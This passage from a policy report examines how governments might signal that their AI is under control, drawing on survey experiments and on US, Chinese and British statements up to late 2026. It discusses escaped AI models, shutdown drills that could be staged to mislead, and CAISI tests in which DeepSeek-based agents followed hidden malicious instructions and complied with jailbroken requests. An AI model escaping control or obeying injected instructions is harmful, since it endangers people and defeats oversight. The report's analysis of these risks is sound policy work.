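| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For every type of cost except reducible costs, participants rated a low-cost signal slightly below one with no cost, though these differences could be due to chance. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. The evidence is weakest for installment costs. Quek calls the difference between high and low installment costs only marginally significant, and the advantage of a high cost over no cost could be due to chance.

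All four groups in the "no cost" column read about a threat that cost X nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap of 1.34 presumably comes mostly from the wording, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind of cost except reducible costs. How a government describes a signal may therefore matter about as much as how costly the signal is.

The result for reducible costs mildly supports the idea of a deposit that a state gets back if it keeps its AI under control. But Quek's Country X got its money back by going to war, and people may find it easier to believe that a state will fight to recover its money than that its engineers can control an AI.

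An earlier experiment by Quek (2016) suggests that senders and receivers can see a signal differently. Senders with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to back down without the signal as with it. Similarly, a government could make a real sacrifice to show that its AI is under control, and its rival could attach no importance to that sacrifice.

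### Reputation and power

Patell and Guest's claim that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible rests on an experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021). The experiment tested an assurance attached to a threat. In March 2018, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans imagined advising their government during a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls Diaoyu. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses.

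The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then judged whether China would leave American forces alone if the United States gave way.

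Participants' average faith in China's assurance, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.72 if China had pressed Vietnam and 2.06 if it had kept the agreement. Chinese military superiority lowered the average from 1.99 to 1.81 and made China's threat more believable by 0.40 points. The record with Vietnam had no clear effect on how believable the threat was, but a record of restraint made participants about 13% less willing to resist China's demand.

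These effects are real but small. Even when China had kept its word, the average participant thought China was about as likely as not to seek more later. China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

The finding about power suggests that a leading AI state's assurances may become less believable as its lead grows. In this scenario, a good record more than made up for superior power, but being stronger in one region is a much smaller advantage than a decisive strategic advantage. No one tested whether a record of admitting accidents would help a state that says its AI is under control.

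Rivals can also judge a state's assurances by its record. Cebul and colleagues cite the example of Libya. Before dismantling his nuclear programme, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government.

### What happens when a state breaks its word?

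Tying hands works only if someone punishes a state for breaking its promise. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, pressing Vietnam for more was both a broken promise and an aggressive act, so people may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken promise. Takei (2025) separated the two in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*.

In May 2024, Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of each group also learned that the build-up broke with the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

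Americans judged China, a rival, more harshly than Japan, an ally, for much the same behaviour. Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16. The share of people who would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points, while the share for Japan fell by 5 points, which could be chance.

A state making promises to a rival therefore risks more of its credibility, which might make those promises more believable. But it might also lose that credibility over something its allies would excuse. If an American model and a British model both escaped after their governments had promised they couldn't, Chinese and American officials might draw different conclusions about which government to trust.

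Takei also asked whether people supported each country's change of policy, wanted to work with its government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons on these questions showed a clear loss, and none showed that China lost more than Japan. People were still willing to cooperate on shared concerns with a country whose promises they doubted. This gives some reason to hope that rivals could warn each other about AI accidents even if neither believed the other's claims that its AI was under control.

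Takei's participants were judging a foreign state. Evidence is mixed on whether citizens punish their own leaders for breaking a promise of peace. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved more of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, and a 2017 experiment by Quek had a similar result. But in 2023 Takei and Paolino repeated Levy and colleagues' design and could not reproduce the effect. A rival would be unwise to assume that American voters will hold their president to a promise about AI.

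### The same signal, seen by different people

In the usual models, everyone can see how costly a signal is. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that how costly a signal seems depends partly on who receives it. People tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. If so, two officials who hear that a rival's largest developer has stopped training for six weeks might disagree about whether the pause is a sacrifice or a routine repair.

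Someone who starts out more suspicious will reasonably end up more suspicious, and this alone isn't bias. In the earlier hypothetical test, 90% of controlled systems and 30% of uncontrolled ones pass. After an honest report of a pass, an official who put the chance that the AI is uncontrolled at 0.4 should lower it to 0.18, and one who began at 0.7 should lower it to 0.44. But if the second official thinks, only because she dislikes the sender, that 60% of its uncontrolled systems would be reported as passing, her estimate falls only to 0.61. More test results from the same sender would do little to reassure her, because she doubts the source.

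Governments also make such judgements in groups. In a large experiment described by Kertzer, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. This experiment, too, concerns threats more than reassurance. But if groups judge control in the same way, a committee that decides in the first days after an escape that a rival has lost control of its AI may be slow to reconsider.

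Statements that are easy to make can still have some effect when a state's behaviour supports them. In survey experiments, staff at American foreign policy think tanks and members of the public judged a hypothetical rising power by its foreign aid and investment. Behaviour that upheld the existing order generally reduced the sense of threat more than reassuring statements did. But when the behaviour was reassuring, there was evidence that statements could reduce the sense of threat much further. For a state that wants to show its AI is under control, this suggests both making a sacrifice and explaining it.

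### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Archives show what real decision-makers paid attention to, but unlike in an experiment, the evidence they saw was not randomly assigned. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo examined how British officials judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. She argues that leaders and intelligence services pay attention to evidence selectively, and that they focus on different kinds.

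According to Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, which draws on some 30,000 documents, leaders often interpret an adversary through their own theories, expectations and needs. They sometimes ignore costly signals and give more weight to less costly but more vivid information, such as a personal encounter. Intelligence services usually concentrate on the adversary's weapons. *Summary and Implications*, the closing chapter of her book, compares this account, called selective attention, with three others, in which observers judge an adversary by its military capabilities, military doctrine or behaviour. Selective attention best fitted the three historical cases in the book.

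Personal impressions can mislead badly. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who could be relied upon once he had given his word, but six months later German troops occupied Prague.

Ronald Reagan's impression of Mikhail Gorbachev served him much better. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. In Moscow in May 1988, after several meetings with Gorbachev, he said those words belonged to another era. He said this months before Gorbachev announced the large troop cuts that theorists cite as a costly signal. But the Soviet Union had already signed a treaty to destroy its intermediate-range missiles and begun to leave Afghanistan, and those actions could also have changed Reagan's mind.

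Neither habit works well for judging evidence about AI control. An intelligence service that counts weapons would probably count chips and data centres, which reveal little about control. A leader who meets the other side's president may correctly judge that the president is sincere, but the president can still be wrong about whether the off switch works. *Q&A* (Debenedetti 2016), an interview with Yarhi-Milo, notes that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. Those experts would be best able to understand a shutdown test.

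A state might therefore need to send different evidence to different parts of its rival's government. A visiting leader could watch a shutdown drill, which would be both vivid and costly, and technical staff could receive the logs. But a state with poor controls could stage an impressive drill on a model that is easy to stop, and the leader might remember the drill better than the staff's objections.

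### How much difference would disbelief make?

When the evidence is strong, a rival can discount it heavily and still be reassured. In the earlier example, an honest report should lower the rival's estimate from 0.4 to 0.18, and the rival attacks only if its estimate is above about 0.32. The rival therefore holds back even if its estimate moves only 38% of the way to 0.18.

When the evidence is barely strong enough, a slightly sceptical rival may still attack. If the rival thinks the sender reports honestly half the time, the same announcement should lower its estimate to 0.31, and the rival will hold back only if it makes at least about 94% of that change. In Yoder and Haynes's game, after seeing their partners cooperate, benign players who refused to cooperate raised their trust only about three-quarters as much as those who cooperated. A rival that made three-quarters of the change would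 stop at about 0.34 and attack. A sender that assumes its rival is perfectly rational may therefore offer too little evidence.

These numbers are only illustrative because nobody knows how much reassurance would change real officials' views. A little evidence suggests that officials respond like other people. Quek cites an experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. Cebul and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at the participants who most resembled policymakers. But little was at stake in these experiments. Yoder and Haynes's students lost only 50 cents for a wrong guess about a partner's type, whereas misjudging a rival's AI could start a war. Higher stakes might make officials think harder or assume the worst more often.

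The biggest gap in these experiments is that they all tested what a state would choose to do, rather than whether it could control its AI. Yoder and Haynes's players knew whether they were benign, and Quek's participants judged whether Country X would keep its word. A closer test of control would use senders who are unsure of their own type and have only an unreliable test of it. Receivers would have to judge both the sender's honesty and the test's accuracy. They might forgive an honest mistake or treat it as a lie, and a state whose AI escaped after it promised that wouldn't happen would need to know which to expect.

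## What have governments said and done about control of their AI?

By December 2026, governments had promised that people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, called for AI to stay under human control, and agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. As far as is publicly known, no government had shown a rival that it could stop its own AI, and no official had said that such assurances were meant to prevent an attack.

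Governments can use official statements to claim that their own AI is under control, to call for control in general, or just to open a channel for talking about accidents. A rival that fears an accident would learn most from a well-supported claim of control, but governments have made very few of these.

| Statement or act | What it amounts to | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French nuclear pledge, 2022 | A promise about their own weapons | Published policy, but not the command systems |
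| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | A shared principle | That both governments published it |
| Xi's remarks, September and November 2026 | A call for control | Nothing |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | A channel | Whether warnings arrive |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | A shared principle, described only by the United States | Nothing |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | A call for control, disclosure and outside checks | Nothing yet |
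| Chinese safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Advice to China's own developers | The text, but not whether developers follow it |
| American tests of Chinese models, 2025 | A claim about a rival's AI | The results, by repeating the tests |

### Who decides on nuclear weapons?

The most specific official pledges about AI concern nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States made much the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. In December 2024 Congress put a similar policy into a defence law.

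In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States would welcome a matching statement from China and Russia. China partly provided one in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published a sentence saying so.

The Lima statement covers less than the 2022 pledge. Suppose an AI system analyses radar data and warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. If the president then orders a launch, a person has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, even if nobody checked the warning. The 2022 pledge seems to rule out relying on an unchecked warning, because it also covers the actions that inform a decision.

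Russia did not join the 2022 pledge. It inherited Perimeter, or the "dead hand", a Soviet system built to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Rendall and colleagues call the dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in charge of those decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. For the pledges, they cite a July 2026 factsheet from the Arms Control Association.

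The most worrying official text is North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, which states that if an attack endangers the country's command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". The law doesn't mention AI, and "automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders. India's published doctrine reserves the decision to retaliate for civilian political leaders, but it dates from 2003 and doesn't mention AI either. Pakistan's foreign minister made a general call for control at the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying that the top priority was to keep human judgment and control over AI. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has made no public promise about who would fire them.

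A rival can read these policies and laws but can't inspect the software in a nuclear command system. Even if it could, an engineer might change the software the next day, much as crews could have reloaded the targets after the 1994 aiming pledge. A rival might learn a little from military exercises, if it could see whether officers had time to question a computer's warning.

These pledges also concern what a state chooses to let AI do, so they are closer to restraint than to control. A government could keep every promise about its missiles and still be unable to stop a model that had escaped from a civilian laboratory. But if a rival believed the pledge, it would expect less damage from an escaped AI and so might be less likely to attack. In the earlier model, if keeping AI away from nuclear weapons cut the rival's loss from 100 to 80, its threshold for attacking would rise from 0.32 to 0.41.

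### The September summit

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time that Xi and President Trump had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

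Xi described what both countries should do. He did not say that Chinese developers could stop their models, and he could have made the same remark whether or not they could.

Each government described the other's position in a way that is hard to reconcile with what the other said. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the private talks, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Hours before the talks, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. That was perhaps the closest he came to claiming that American AI was under control, but prosecutors can punish a company for an accident without being able to stop the AI that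 caused it.

The main American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the fact sheet announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. China confirmed both. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

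The choice of term matters because, if the channel covers "super intelligence" incidents, one government might think it applies to any AI while the other thinks it applies only to the most powerful models.

The two countries had tried to start such talks before, and a channel that both governments confirmed was progress by comparison. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a modest result because neither side explained what form they would take. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI but the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The summit also included talk of "standard guardrails", but The Next Web noted that the two governments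 had never publicly agreed on what these would cover.

### What could the incident channel do?

The channel began as an American proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents related to national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The article also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in the week of the summit.

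The 1971 nuclear accident agreement made a similar promise and described the events that each side had to report, but the fact sheet does not define an AI incident. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for warnings, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

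A warning is most useful if it arrives early. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI inside a military network and think there is a 30% chance that it got there by accident. China then warns them that one of its models has escaped. If governments send such warnings after 80% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 40% of deliberate attacks, the chance that this was an accident rises only to 46%.

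A warning that arrives before anyone in the United States has noticed the intrusion is evidence of an accident, because an attacker would rarely draw attention to an attack that was still secret. If governments send these early warnings after half of all accidents but only 5% of attacks, receiving one raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 30% to 81%.

However, a government can send an early warning only if it learns of the escape quickly. It would probably hear from a private company, which may itself be slow to notice, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach. Even if the channel were always open, warnings could come too late to be convincing.

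A rival would learn little from silence on the channel, because a state would be just as quiet if it had no escapes as if it had some that it hadn't noticed or reported.

Company leaders asked for more than this. At the Security Council the day before the White House talks, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and set up a global alert system last. The United States and China started with the alerts, which are the easiest part because neither side has to let the other check anything.

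Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, see more value in simply talking. In *Before the first AI crisis*, they argue that the two countries need a habit of communicating before an emergency. This seems right, since officials who already know each other should find it easier to judge whether an unexpected warning is sincere. The two countries also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A military line might matter more than the AI channel if an escaped model reached a weapons system.

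### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately.

Nine days earlier, in a speech quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Each government could learn something from such an exchange about how the other controls its AI, but China's public summary of the planned talks did not list those subjects.

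The two governments then gave different accounts of what the leaders had agreed. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It says Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

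This makes the Shenzhen understanding weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described and preferred not to publicise it. But if a Chinese military AI later acted alone, Beijing could say it had never made the promise.

Bessent's wording was also loose. He spoke of "any military decisions" at one point and of "major" military actions at others. A commander who approved an operation and then let AI choose every target would arguably satisfy the second version. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

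Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal on 30 November 2026: countries should agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

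The sentence about human control is a general call for control, much like Xi's. The parts about disclosure and independent checks could be more useful to a worried rival. If China and the United States had to publish reports of serious incidents and let outsiders examine their developers' safeguards, each would gain some evidence about the other. The quality of that evidence would depend on who did the checking and whether they could see the newest models.

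Britain will need American support, which looks doubtful. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The compact might survive as a list of voluntary principles, but a state could sign those whether or not its AI was under control, so signing would give rivals little reason to believe that it was.

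Burnham has done less at home so far. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), from Business Quarter, reports that he wants international principles before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. A law that let ministers halt a training run in Britain would be better evidence of control than a speech to other countries.

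### What governments ask of their own developers

Chinese official documents discuss loss of control in more detail than the country's leaders have in their short remarks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day gather outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0, published a year later, added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, also mentions AI security incidents.

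These documents are good evidence that Chinese officials have thought about runaway AI, but much weaker evidence that developers can prevent it. The framework is advisory, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. China's binding rules for chatbots and similar public services, in force since August 2023, mainly cover content, data and users' rights. They show that the state can keep a product off the market, but not that it can stop a model in training.

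Translation could also cause misunderstanding. Chinese officials often ask for "controllable" technology, and for years they have used the word partly to mean that the technology doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. If a Chinese official promised "controllable" AI, an American reader could think the official meant AI that people can shut down, when the official meant AI that doesn't rely on foreign chips.

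*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes the most advanced systems hard to rely on in defence. It recommends investing in research on interpretability and control. The admission is believable, like other admissions of weakness, but a nervous rival could take it as confirmation that American AI isn't fully under control.

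### Grading a rival's models

Under the same plan, the Commerce Department was to evaluate Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests comparing three models from China's DeepSeek with American models.

Some of the tests measured a limited kind of control. CAISI ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models. In another test, when evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

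These results show that outsiders could easily misdirect DeepSeek's models, but not whether DeepSeek's engineers could stop a model that resisted them. No American model had to pass a shutdown test for comparison.

CAISI's method is more relevant here than its scores. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the American government could download the models and test them on its own computers without asking China. This removes most of the obstacles to believing an assurance, because the rival chooses the tests and sees every result, including the failures.

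But publishing the weights also gives up control. DeepSeek can't switch off a copy running in another country or stop someone from removing the model's safeguards. A state that let rivals inspect its AI this way would show them that it could no longer recall the model. The rivals would also learn nothing about unreleased models.

The American government used the results to promote American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that they showed American dominance, and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. Chinese engineers could repeat the tests to check the numbers, but even if every number was right, a Chinese official would have good reason to doubt that CAISI had picked its tests impartially.

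DeepSeek had published its own, milder assessment less than two weeks earlier, in a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and said that adding its filtering system made the model much safer. CAISI tested later versions, used different methods and ran the models without that system, so the two assessments don't directly contradict each other. But they show how two governments could each cite a careful test and disagree about whether the same company's AI is safe.

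Beijing has tended to object to the motive for such criticism. When several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025, China's foreign ministry said it opposed politicising trade and technology. According to China's account of a White House meeting in September 2026, Xi said China and the United States should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". In the November interview in which he announced the military agreement, Bessent still called Chinese models dangerous and said people were using them in cyberattacks.

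### Why do governments say these things?

Bessent came closest to the idea that reassurance could prevent a conflict. In his November speech he said that the US–China dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He may have meant that China might mistake an accident for an attack, but he didn't mention sabotage, and he could equally have meant trade or the general state of relations.

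The lack of a clearer statement is only weak evidence that governments don't have this motive. An official who said "we are telling you this so that you won't sabotage our data centres" would be admitting that the data centres were vulnerable, and might prompt a rival to consider sabotage. If any government has offered private assurances about its AI, the public may learn of them only from leaks, as it did with American worries about Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

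Still, other motives explain the public record well enough. The simplest is a shared fear of accidents. Analysts told ABC News that out-of-control AI would in theory threaten both countries, and that terrorists could use AI against either. A government with this fear wants early warning of the other side's accidents, whether or not it expects to be attacked. Of all the measures, the incident channel fits this motive best.

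Concern for China's diplomatic standing probably explains much of what Xi said. Roytburg notes that Xi's line about human control was very similar to what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and that it let Beijing look responsible while Trump was rejecting new rules. In July, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, many of them poorer countries that want access to AI. Xi may have been addressing those countries as much as Washington when he talked about human control.

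Trade may also be part of the explanation. The September talks on AI took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Looser American controls on chips were among Xi's main requests that week. If China seems careful with AI, the United States has a harder time arguing that selling chips to China is dangerous. Companies have a similar interest in looking safe, because customers in other countries are choosing between American and Chinese models.

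In the United States, domestic politics has mostly discouraged the government from reassuring rivals. Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September, which makes it hard for him to explain to China how well the United States guards against a runaway AI. In Britain, Burnham has the opposite incentive, since Parliament is pressing him to act and an international plan lets him show concern before he has a bill.

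Each side also has a theory about why the other wants to talk. Asia Times (2026) reported before the summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. Readers who believed this would probably treat an American assurance as a negotiating tactic.

American officials have said their greatest worry about AI is that China will get ahead. In June Bessent called this America's biggest risk from AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). These are fears of Chinese domination, so proof that China can stop its AI would do little to calm them.
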